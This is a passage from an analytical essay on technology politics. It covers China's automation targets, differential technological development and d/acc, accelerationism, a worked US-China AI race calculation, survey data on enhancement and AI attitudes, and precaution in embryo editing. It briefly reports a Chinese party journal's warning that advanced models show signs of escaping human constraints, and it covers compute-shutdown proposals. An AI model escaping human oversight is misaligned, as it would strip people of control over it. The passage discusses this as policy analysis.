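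Her most detailed evidence is about robots. *Upgrading China Through Automation*, a summary of the study by Than (2021), reports that she interviewed 92 officials, managers and workers connected with electronics manufacturing in Guangdong between 2017 and 2019. Local governments had set numerical targets for replacing workers with machines, and officials were evaluated on whether they met them. Managers told her that the robots did less than officials believed. Consumer electronics had become so delicate, and models changed so often, that people were still better at much of the assembly. One interviewee concluded that "the human body is magic". Yet most manufacturers kept exaggerating what robots could do, according to Lei (2022), in *Upgrading China through Automation*, because it brought them money and prestige from officials who had targets to meet. Managers also said that demand for labour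 in Guangdong had fallen because production had moved to cheaper countries such as Vietnam, not because of automation.

Most of the low-skilled workers supported the policy that excluded them. Those in their twenties expected to find other work, on delivery platforms or operating robots. Those in their thirties had families to support and worried most, while those in their forties planned to retire to their home towns. Timur Ergen, another reviewer, remarks on how little open discontent Lei found. The workers' support counts against the assumption that people who lose from a policy would vote against it if they could, although workers who have no independent unions and hear little public criticism have had little chance to form another view. Lei also documents protests by migrants over their children's schooling and by delivery workers over their conditions.

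The winners were mainly the internet companies, highly educated workers and, in some places, property developers. In Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, official campaigns closed or drove away "low-end" businesses. The telecommunications company Huawei and real estate replaced them, but in a few outlying towns nothing did. Many factory workers moved to delivery platforms, where software supervises couriers so closely that they compare themselves to autonomous vehicles. Software engineers have more prestige but often work illegally long hours. Officials regulated the internet companies lightly to help them grow, then decided that they had become a threat and cracked down, wiping out hundreds of billions of dollars of their value.

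Lei concludes that China's rigid politics is holding back the technology it is supposed to promote. Her interviews are convincing about how officials and managers inflate figures, but they cannot show how much this slows the country down. *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) treats China as a success that other authoritarian governments find appealing. Both accounts may be right, because a state can waste a lot of money on useless robots and still end up with excellent companies. Chinese firms now build some of the world's strongest AI models. Lei's findings about who bears the burden of the policy hold whether or not it works.

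She contrasts China with Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments also promoted new industries. They supported only a few sectors, and did not crack down on firms for being obsolete or discriminate in the same way against people with less education. Both also became democracies as they turned to technology, which limited what officials could do and brought a more inclusive welfare state. Both places are far smaller than China, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of democracy, but it suggests that a government can steer industry without this kind of discrimination.

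### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom worries less about who gains from a technology than about whether anyone survives it. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, a paper of 2002, called for "differential technological development", which means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He reasons as follows:

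1. If a feasible technology would make a lot of money, governments probably cannot prevent its development, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance.
2. For some technologies, such as self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, a single breach of a ban could be fatal.
3. But people can affect how soon each technology arrives, and so perhaps the order in which technologies arrive.
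4. They should therefore try to have defences ready before many people can get hold of the weapon.

Suppose laboratories will be able to make a new pathogen in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen, leaving the world exposed for five years. Developing the vaccine five years sooner would close that gap, and so would delaying the pathogen by five years. Doubling the speed of all research would only shorten the gap to two and a half years, and the danger would begin in year five instead of year ten.

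Bostrom originally offered the idea as an alternative to slowing all technology, as the EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains. Climate policy already works this way to some extent, since governments favour low-emission technologies that can replace dirtier ones. The working paper *Differential technology development* uses this example to propose the same approach to other risks. In a later version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the approach could guide research funding and regulation, particularly for synthetic biology and AI.

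It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but also makes it less afraid of retaliation and so more able to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let a company influence their minds. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. It also included superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. He thought it would help people deal with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now count work on superintelligence as a safety measure.

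Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology despite their commercial potential. He adds that differential development assumes that the cure for technology is more technology, which moves power towards technical experts. Bostrom touches on this problem when he says that how much "we" can affect depends on how we define "we". Carrico would want to settle who "we" are first. An army, a health ministry and a drug company could all adopt Bostrom's principle and fund quite different things.

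Buterin is more definite about where power should lie. He advocates defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving a central authority more control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that these aims support each other, because people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a strong protector who might stay in power for good. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket testers detect the virus in the air, filters remove much of it, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home, and the disease is gone within two months. He distrusts central control because the people at the centre may cause the danger or misjudge it. His examples include the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that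 Covid spreads through the air.

The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who pointed out that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, long before anyone had built the defences. His first answer is to make users, and the companies that offer or develop AI, legally liable for the damage it does. He might also extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. This is a large concession, because three bodies that can switch off most of the world's AI hardware amount to a central authority, even if they leave ordinary laptops alone, and he needs them when the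 stakes are highest.

### How accelerationism differs

Accelerationists want technological change in general to go faster. The best-known recent group, effective accelerationism or e/acc, formed online in 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar views to a wide audience with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) describes the manifesto as a case for building technology through markets and capitalism, and against an ideology that would preserve the world as it is. Buterin wrote the essay in response to Andreessen (Fortune, 2023) and used it to introduce defensive acceleration.

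Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' outlook. He believes that technology and growth have on the whole done people enormous good, and that delay does great harm. But he wants to choose which technologies to accelerate, and he sees no benefit in faster progress on weapons. Carrico rejects the accelerationists' premise because he thinks there is no single thing called technology to speed up. The officials Lei describes are not accelerationists either, since they closed old industries and later reined in the companies they had favoured.

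Nielsen's doubtful cases give accelerationists a good argument. If well-informed people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive, officials who try to choose may do harm, and buyers and investors may choose better. But a product can be profitable for its maker and useful to its buyer while endangering everyone else. The same uncertainty makes it harder to be confident that speeding up everything would be safe. Nielsen recommends continually re-evaluating the choices, with independent judgments from many sources, which seems better than refusing to choose.

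### Chinese and American AI strategy

In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and intelligent devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In *Xi Jinping’s Plan to Save China Through Science*, Greer describes the state's central task as building an industrial and scientific system that can reach new technological frontiers. This is techno-developmentalism in Lei's sense. The numerical targets could lead to the problem she found with robots, because local officials could raise adoption figures by counting unused software.

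In November 2026 Chinese officials put more emphasis on control. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

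These statements may fit the pattern in Lei's account of the internet companies, in which officials let a new industry grow with few rules and tighten control when it seems to threaten the state. Lyu already suggests that generative AI is producing a new generation of "new birds". Setting standards before a serious accident would improve on this pattern. But a promise of legislation and an essay do not show that the government would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, and neither gives Chinese citizens a larger say.

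The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and exports of American AI to allies. Lighter regulation is close to accelerationism, while help with construction and exports is nearer to techno-developmentalism, which also has supporters outside the government. American Affairs describes a coalition of trade hawks, defence technologists and policy experts who fear Chinese dominance and want the state to do more to speed up innovation. The plan also included some differential development, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and researching how to understand and control AI systems.

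In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, which would leave state legislatures with less say over a technology that affects their voters. That month he also announced that the chip company Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 processors to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds, although the Action Plan had called for stricter enforcement of export controls.

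### Whether a rival is a reason to hurry

Supporters of rapid AI development often say that their country must stay ahead of a rival. In an essay for the IEET, Carrico complained that supposedly neutral policy discussion takes corporate and military competition as its starting point and so endorses it without argument. The competition is real, and one government cannot end it by ignoring it. But it is a reason to hurry only if coming second would be very bad, hurrying would preserve the lead, and the lead is worth the extra accidents that haste may cause.

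A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on them. Suppose that two countries are equally likely to be the first to develop a powerful AI system. If one of them works carefully, the chance of an accident that ruins both is 5 per cent. If it hurries, this rises to 15 per cent, but its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Score coming first as 100, ruin as 0 and coming second as L. The country's expected scores are then:

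- Careful: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × L) = 47.5 + 0.475L
- Hurried: 0.85 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × L) = 59.5 + 0.255L

Hurrying scores better only if L is below about 55, so coming second would have to be nearly half as bad as ruin. The calculation also leaves out the rival's reaction. If the rival hurries too, the odds return to even while the risk stays at 15 per cent or more, and both countries are worse off than if both had been careful.

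A government may answer that its rival will hurry regardless, so caution would only give away the lead. Evidence bears on this prediction. Jin, in *America Is Fueling Chinese Techno-Nationalism*, argues that American restrictions backfired because China responded by building up its own technology with an intensity unseen since Mao's nuclear weapons programme. If so, the American effort to stay ahead has made China more determined. But an example from Nielsen suggests that a restriction can hold a rival back even if it also provokes it. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China since 2018. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over a decade.

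The rival argument therefore supports some measures much better than others. Protecting a model from theft or withholding chips can preserve a lead without making an accident more likely, whereas skipping safety tests to preserve it raises that risk. The decision to sell H200 chips is hard to reconcile with the belief that the lead is decisive. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, but that is a reason to compete for market share, not to rush to build the most powerful system.

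In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that advances that benefit attack and defence equally are good for security when they come from countries "we identify as responsible", because they increase "our" superiority over potential enemies. Every government is likely to consider itself responsible, so this condition is of little use without a test of responsibility that a rival could also accept.

### The charge of technological determinism

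Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows a course people cannot change. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise this belief in both people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to be a catastrophe. They argue that both groups assume that superhuman AI will arrive and ask how to live with it, when citizens could be asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

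The charge is strongest against the claim that one country must build a dangerous system because another will. If both governments reason this way, each will see the system as inevitable, although whether it is built depends on what each expects the other to do. Lind quotes Xi's declaration that "No force can stop China's scientific and technological development!" His government would hardly need so many subsidies and targets if that were literally true. Accelerationists who call progress unstoppable similarly have difficulty explaining why they campaign for it.

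Bostrom is more of a determinist about whether a lucrative technology will arrive than about when. He says only that it will "probably" arrive, and he bases this claim on political conditions that governments could change. He hedges less about superintelligence, whose dangers he says people must face "at some point no matter what". Buterin thinks that attempts to hold technology back cannot work forever, but he accepts that they have worked so far with nuclear weapons. Bioconservatives who seek bans are not determinists, and Fukuyama explicitly rejects the idea that nobody can stop a technology.

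Loi and colleagues go too far when they call the expectation of superhuman AI an assumption without evidence. Someone who thinks it likely because AI has improved so fast is making a forecast, and can still campaign to prevent it. In 2013 Carrico wrote that faster chips would no more produce a superintelligent AI than a growing pile of abacuses would, and he regarded such talk as a distraction from practical matters like network security. Chips do not turn into AI by themselves, as he said, but companies and governments spent enormous sums on AI research, and the results have gone far beyond what he thought plausible. Citizens who dismissed the forecasts as he did would have been late to join the political struggle he wanted them to take part in.

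## Whether the positions form a single axis of opinion

People who want to change the course of technology need allies, and whom they can find depends partly on how opinions about different technologies correlate. If people who reject gene editing usually also reject brain implants and AI, and for similar reasons, bioconservatism could become a lasting political force. Otherwise, the term covers several separate disputes in which the same people sometimes take the same side.

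### Hughes's third dimension

Hughes starts from two dimensions that he thinks shaped twentieth-century politics. The economic dimension covers taxes, trade unions, regulation and the welfare state, and the cultural dimension covers religion, nationalism, women's equality and sexual freedom. Social democrats are progressive on both, and the American New Right is conservative on both. Libertarians are conservative only on economics, and populists are conservative only on culture.

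In his 2009 essay Hughes added a third dimension, "biopolitics", with transhumanists at one end and bioconservatives at the other. He thought it was not quite at right angles to the other two but still independent of them. People who otherwise oppose each other can be allies on this dimension. A social democrat and a libertarian who disagree about taxes may both defend a memory-improving drug, and a feminist and a Catholic conservative who disagree about abortion may both want the drug banned. Hughes also placed disputes over embryo screening, very long lives and the rights of great apes on this dimension. He expected bioconservatives to base rights on being human and transhumanists to grant them to any intelligent being.

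Carrico, who thinks there is no separate politics of technology, rejects this third dimension. Hughes reports that Carrico also sees no reason for technoprogressives to ally with libertarians or left bioconservatives.

Hughes himself gave up the third dimension in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* (2020), concluding that the culture wars had absorbed it. Republicans and Democrats had come to disagree about climate science, stem cells and then masks during the Covid pandemic, and educated people were more hopeful about new technology. In a 2018 survey he cites, 38 per cent of Americans with postgraduate education thought automation had helped workers in general, against 19 per cent of those without a degree. He still thinks the three-dimensional map describes intellectuals, which is plausible because their disputes in the Bush years suggested it to him.

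### Up and down

A rival scheme sorts people by whether they accept limits on what humanity can become. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, called himself an "up-winger" in a 1973 manifesto. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, explains that FM-2030 accepted no human predicament as permanent. FM-2030 regarded both left and right as "down" because they only tried to improve life within existing limits.

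Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later turned the idea into a political forecast. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller predicts that left and right will each split and recombine, with technocrats and libertarians allying on the "up" side against people who are cautious about risk and concerned for the environment. Dan Zimmer traces both sides to cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves. Up-wingers took from it the idea that intelligence is information processing, which need not happen in a human body, while down-wingers took the idea that people belong to complex systems they can't master. Gardels, in *The Clash Between Technology & Ecology*, presents Zimmer's division as a new layer on top of left and right, with enthusiasm for AI on the "up" side.

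The scheme fits some of the people in this dispute poorly. Thomas counts Bostrom, who defends enhancement, among the up-wingers, but Bostrom also wants to delay dangerous technologies. Kass opposes cloning for reasons that have little to do with ecology. Thomas, who sides with the "down" camp, admits that hardly anyone in it uses the name. He also describes an alliance between technology billionaires and President Trump, whereas Hughes in 2020 linked optimism about technology with the cultural left. If both descriptions are roughly right, the link between party and views on technology depends on which groups need each other at the time.

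The schemes make different predictions about ordinary people:

| Scheme | What should best predict someone's view of a new technology |
|---|---|
| Hughes, 2009 | Their views of other biotechnologies, even among people who agree about economics and culture |
| Carrico | Their ordinary politics, and who bears the costs and gets the benefits of that technology |
| Hughes, 2020 | Their education and their side in the culture wars |
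| Fuller and Zimmer | Their attitude to limits in general, which should also predict their view of AI |

### How to test for a single dimension

If the positions form a single axis, a person's view of gene editing should predict their view of brain implants and of AI, even among people of the same religion and party. This condition matters because religion alone can make opinions look connected. Suppose that half of a population is devout. Each devout person has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting gene editing and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of rejecting implants. For everyone else, both chances are 40 per cent. In the whole population, 67 per cent of those who reject gene editing also reject implants, compared with 50 per cent of those who accept it, even though the two opinions are unrelated within each group.

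Support can differ between technologies even if opinions lie on a single axis. Implants may be harder to accept than a wearable machine, just as some exam questions are harder than others. If so, nearly everyone who accepts the implant should also accept the machine, and groups of people should fall in roughly the same order of support for each technology.

### Opinions about enhancement

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people about three technologies: a computer chip in the brain for processing information faster and more accurately, gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, and an AI-guided exoskeleton (a wearable robotic frame) for lifting heavy things at work. For each one, people chose between the view that its widespread use is "meddling with nature" and crosses a line, and the view that it is no different from how humans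 always try to better themselves.

According to Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 63 per cent of respondents said implants would be meddling with nature and 52 per cent said the same of gene editing, but 62 per cent accepted exoskeletons. At least a quarter must therefore have called implants meddling with nature while accepting exoskeletons. This is consistent both with a single axis of opinion, on which some technologies are easier to accept than others, and with people judging each technology separately.

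Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* (2022) compares religious groups among the 5,107 adults who answered questions about implants, gene editing and exoskeletons. Among highly religious people, 81 per cent condemned implants, 72 per cent gene editing and 48 per cent exoskeletons. Among the least religious, 64 per cent accepted gene editing and 78 per cent exoskeletons, but half still condemned implants. So religion explains part of the pattern, but much of the unease about implants has another source.

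White evangelical Protestants were more likely than Black Protestants to condemn gene editing (72 to 57 per cent) but less likely to condemn exoskeletons (47 to 55 per cent). Chance may account for some of the second difference, which is small. If the reversal is real, a single axis can't explain it. The exoskeleton question mentioned jobs in manufacturing and construction, so it may have raised worries about work that are unrelated to human nature.

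Opinions varied greatly with a technology's purpose and method. When Pew described faster thinking without specifying a method, 47 per cent were excited. When it described a surgical implant, 13 per cent thought the idea good for society and 56 per cent thought it bad. Yet 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. For gene editing, 71 per cent favoured treating a person's existing condition, while 74 per cent opposed making a baby more attractive. Most people said they would find implants more acceptable if users could switch the effects on and off, though some may have remained opposed.

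Carrico could cite these answers as evidence that people judge particular uses of a technology, and care about consent and control. But Sandel and Fukuyama also distinguish curing the sick from redesigning the healthy. The public doesn't draw the line quite where they do, because about half of respondents condemned gene editing even to prevent serious disease in babies. Some opposition may come from fear of competition. Sixty per cent expected that most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread, and 73 per cent expected that most parents would feel pressure to edit their baby's genes if gene editing did.

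Hughes, following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, attributed right-wing bioconservatism partly to a fear of spiritual pollution, which resembles Kass's repugnance. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues tested a related idea by having people read about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. People more sensitive to sexual disgust and more concerned with purity condemned this more strongly, and people who knew more science fiction were more approving.

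In 2022, Mika Koverola and colleagues reported a similar link with disgust in six experiments on brain implants. Participants generally accepted implants that relieved an ailment or raised someone to the best human performance, but were more opposed to implants that gave superhuman abilities. The researchers could choose which story each participant read but not the participant's sensitivity to disgust, so the link is only a correlation. It suggests that objections to uploading and to implants have a common source. But dispositions such as sensitivity to disgust are also more common among conservatives, so they may belong to Hughes's cultural dimension.

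### Surveys that ask about enhancement and AI together

The closest thing to a direct test is a survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies moral concern for animals and machines. It asks whether people support global bans on AI-enhanced humans, on robot-human hybrids and on sentience in AI, meaning a capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2022) reports results from a representative sample of 1,232 Americans in late 2021. Among those with an opinion, 63 per cent supported banning enhanced humans, 65 per cent hybrids and 58 per cent sentient AI. About 15 per cent, on average, had no opinion.

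For 2023, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 71 per cent support for banning enhanced humans, 72 per cent for banning hybrids and 70 per cent for banning sentient AI, and 59 per cent opposition to mind uploading. These similar figures don't prove that the same people supported each ban. Given the 71 and 70 per cent figures, at least 41 per cent of people with a view on both must have supported banning both enhanced humans and sentient AI. About 50 per cent would have supported both bans if the two opinions were unrelated.

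Correlations between people's answers are better evidence. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 and averaged each person's answers about the three bans into an index of caution. More cautious people were more likely to think that AI could wipe out humanity and that it threatened them, their country and future generations. They attributed less of a mind to language models and were less concerned about how people treat AI systems. Hughes's old map predicts this pattern because it puts opponents of enhancement and opponents of rights for machines at the same end. But in the 2021 survey, caution did not correlate with moral concern for sentient AI, so the pattern may depend on how the questions were worded or on what was in the news.

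A more basic weakness of the index is that all three questions concern AI or robots, and the one on human enhancement refers to "AI-enhanced humans". Someone who fears AI but has no objection to gene editing could support every ban. Respondents also have to say whether they agree with statements, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about a genetic or chemical enhancement that uses no AI, then compare answers within religious and political groups.

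The newest AIMS figures come from November and December 2024, although the institute ran another wave in 2025. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) puts support for a ban on sentient AI at 66 per cent in a representative sample of 1,099 adults. It gives 62 per cent for 2023, eight points below the figure in *AI policy insights*. The institute ran two surveys that year, one on morality and one on safety, which may explain the difference. Support in 2024 was only 57 per cent among 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Prolific sample was more liberal and less religious, but political differences accounted for only about 2 per cent of the gap between the two samples in caution about sentient AI. Political outlook may therefore matter less to this kind of caution than Hughes's later view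 implies. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that in earlier waves, trust in government, AI companies and AI systems helped to predict support for bans, as did the perceived risk of AI.

The comparison with Prolific also gives reason for caution about Hughes's 2005 survey, in which progressive transhumanists outnumbered libertarian ones. Prolific balanced its sample by age, sex, ethnicity and party, but its result was still nine points below that of the representative sample. Hughes surveyed a small, self-selected group of transhumanists, so his results can't establish the true ratio of progressives to libertarians among transhumanists or whether the wider public's opinions have a third dimension.

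### Why Americans worry about AI

In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and finds more negative than positive views in each, although the size of the majority depends on whether people can choose a middle answer.

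None of this shows that most Americans are bioconservatives. A person can want AI to slow down because it might take their job or cause a disaster, and have no objection to altering human beings. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Religious and moral convictions rarely change so much in a year, so the timing points to causes other than settled beliefs about human nature. The share has stayed close to 52 per cent since, and was at that level again in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults.

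Age differences also suggest that views on enhancement and AI don't fall on a single axis. In Pew's 2021 survey, adults under 30 were generally more open to enhancement than older adults. Young adults have since become steadily more worried about AI, and Park reports growing concern among Americans about job losses. Someone in their twenties may like the idea of better eyesight and still worry that AI will threaten their first office job.

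In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Latin Americans are generally more religious than Europeans, so religious unease about tampering with nature is unlikely to explain the difference. Incomes, job prospects and trust in government also vary between these regions, and national averages do not show which individuals hold which views.

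Party differences are the hardest to fit on a single axis. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. White evangelicals, who vote heavily Republican, were the Christian group most opposed to implants and gene editing. If the same attitude lay behind both worries, Republicans should be at least as alarmed about AI as Democrats. The figures also fit poorly with Hughes's later expectation that the cultural left would be the more hopeful side. Some Republicans may be following President Trump, who has promoted the AI industry, and their answers could change under another leader. For now, a coalition of people opposed to gene editing and people alarmed by AI would have to include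 many voters from opposing parties, who may not share each other's reasons.

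## The burden of proof and the editing of human embryos

People who oppose a technology for different reasons can still agree on who must prove what before anyone uses it. The precautionary principle, in its stronger versions, puts the burden of proof on those who want to introduce the technology. The proactionary principle puts most of the burden on those who want to restrict it. Heritable genome editing alters the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. It is a hard case for both principles because a mistake could last for generations, but a ban leaves some couples unable to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs.

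### Precaution and proaction

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It doesn't require governments to ban anything, but where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

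The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, held a meeting at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin. The resulting *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, "including no action".

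The standard objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made well known, is that it forbids both acting and not acting. National Geographic's *Pro and Con* reports that 7.9 million children a year, 6 per cent of all births, have a serious defect of at least partly genetic origin. If editing could prevent some of these defects, a ban would also threaten health, and its supporters would have to prove it safe. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objects on his blog, The Technium, that inaction has harms and unintended effects of its own.

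A defender of the principle can point to its requirement to examine alternatives. If people can avoid the same harm in a safer way, the principle favours that way rather than forbidding everything. This answers the objection for couples who can screen their embryos instead of editing them. Where no safer way exists, the principle protects the present state of affairs only because nobody has to propose it, which is close to status quo bias.

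Max More, a philosopher and an early leader of transhumanism, proposed *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as a replacement for the precautionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. More asks decision-makers to rely on science "rather than collective emotional reactions", which excludes Kass's appeal to repugnance. He also asks them to give harm from restrictions and lost opportunities as much weight as direct harm, and to keep any measure in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

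Critics object that this approach works by trial and error, so it suits technologies whose errors people can correct. A drug company can withdraw a harmful pill, but nobody can withdraw a harmful edit once the people who carry it have had children. Max More foresaw the problem, and a post on Econlib (2007) quotes his rule that irreversible or persistent effects take priority over passing ones. Under the same rule, however, more certain threats take priority over less certain ones. The irreversible harms of a new edit are also the hardest to estimate, so the two priorities conflict just where a regulator needs guidance.

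### What a trial is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much testing matters. Suppose a technology has a 95 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of causing harm of 300. A trial costs 1 and catches 80 per cent of the harmful cases in time to stop them.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 | −5.5 |
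| Ban | No gain and no loss | 0 |
| Trial first, then release unless it reveals harm | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 × 0.2 − 1 | +5.5 |

The trial does better than either a ban or immediate release. Strong precaution would lead to a ban, since nobody can prove the technology harmless. An enthusiast might release it at once because success is nineteen times as likely as failure, but More's own instruction to weigh the size of the harm counts against that.

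If the trial catches a share *d* of the harmful cases, its value is 9.5 − 15(1 − *d*) − 1, or 15*d* − 6.5. This is above zero, and so better than a ban, only if *d* is more than about 43 per cent. So two people who care equally about the benefits and the harms may still disagree about a ban because one of them trusts the tests more.

The larger the harm, the more harmful cases the trial has to catch to beat a ban. If the harm is 3,000 instead of 300, perhaps because many descendants inherit it, the trial has to catch about 94 per cent of them. False alarms matter less, since with the original figures the 80 per cent trial would still beat the ban if it wrongly rejected half of the good cases. The example also assumes that the trial itself hurts nobody, which is false for embryo editing because the only full trial is a pregnancy and then a child's whole life.

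### Whether anyone can test an edited embryo

A regulator would therefore want to find bad edits before the pregnancy begins. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Crispr, the most familiar editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell then repairs the cut, ideally by copying a template that scientists supply. Sometimes Crispr cuts in the wrong place or the cell repairs the cut badly, and occasionally a whole chromosome is lost. Crispr may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, or edit them in different ways, producing a mosaic, an embryo whose cells have slightly different DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may miss bad edits in the rest.

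Suppose that a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic takes five cells at random. The chance that at least one of them carries the edit is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. On the example's figures, that is just too low to justify going ahead. If a fifth of the cells carry the edit, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Actual tests would do worse, because clinics take the cells from the outer layer that forms the placenta and reading a single cell's whole genome produces errors. In 2020 the American national academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before implantation.

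Better editing tools might make the test less important. In the example, releasing the technology without any trial is better than a ban once the chance of harm is below about 3.2 per cent. Two newer techniques, base editing and prime editing, rewrite DNA without cutting through both strands. Undark reports that researchers using prime editing in ordinary body cells got fewer than one unintended insertion or deletion per 500 edits. Embryos may behave differently, and Dieter Egli of Columbia University, who edits them, told Undark that nobody had tested these tools extensively in embryos. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

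Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos in research, thinks a well-funded company could solve the problem of mosaics for particular diseases within a few years. He works for a reproductive biotechnology company and may be optimistic, but he also says the problem has received too little attention. If he is right, present tests are a poor guide to what is possible.

### How few couples need editing

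The benefits in the calculation depend on how many people have no other way to avoid a disease. Cystic fibrosis, for example, affects only people who inherit two faulty copies of a gene. Two healthy carriers have a one in four chance of passing on both. If they make five embryos, the chance that all five will have the disease is about one in a thousand, so the couple can nearly always screen the embryos and implant a healthy one. Screening can't help if every embryo will have the disease, as happens when both parents have two faulty copies.

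A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involved couples in this position. A ten-year ban would therefore affect fewer than 120 American births. The academies' report suggested that there might be as many as 200 such couples in India with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease. Some of them would choose adoption or a sperm or egg donor, but the harm from waiting would still fall mostly on Africans.

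Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises one of the editing companies, would begin with these couples. If the technique proved safe, she would extend it to women who produce only a few embryos and might need many rounds of IVF to get a healthy one. But the leading methods inject Crispr before anyone can tell which embryos have the faulty gene, so doctors would have to edit the healthy embryos too, exposing them to risk with no possible benefit.

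Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, also argues from how rare the medical need is. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, he told the audience that editing embryos to cure disease had no real benefit, and showed a slide describing germline modification as "only for enhancement". The Center for Genetics and Society has long cited the same fact as a reason for a ban. Both are right that the medical case is small. But experts doubt that editing would effectively enhance intelligence and similar traits, because these depend on large numbers of genes and on upbringing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an organiser of the meeting, hopes that a more intelligent generation could help humanity survive artificial intelligence. A baby edited today would not be an adult until the mid-2040s, so the plan could work only if AI remains manageable until then.

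### From the Oviedo Convention to a ten-year moratorium

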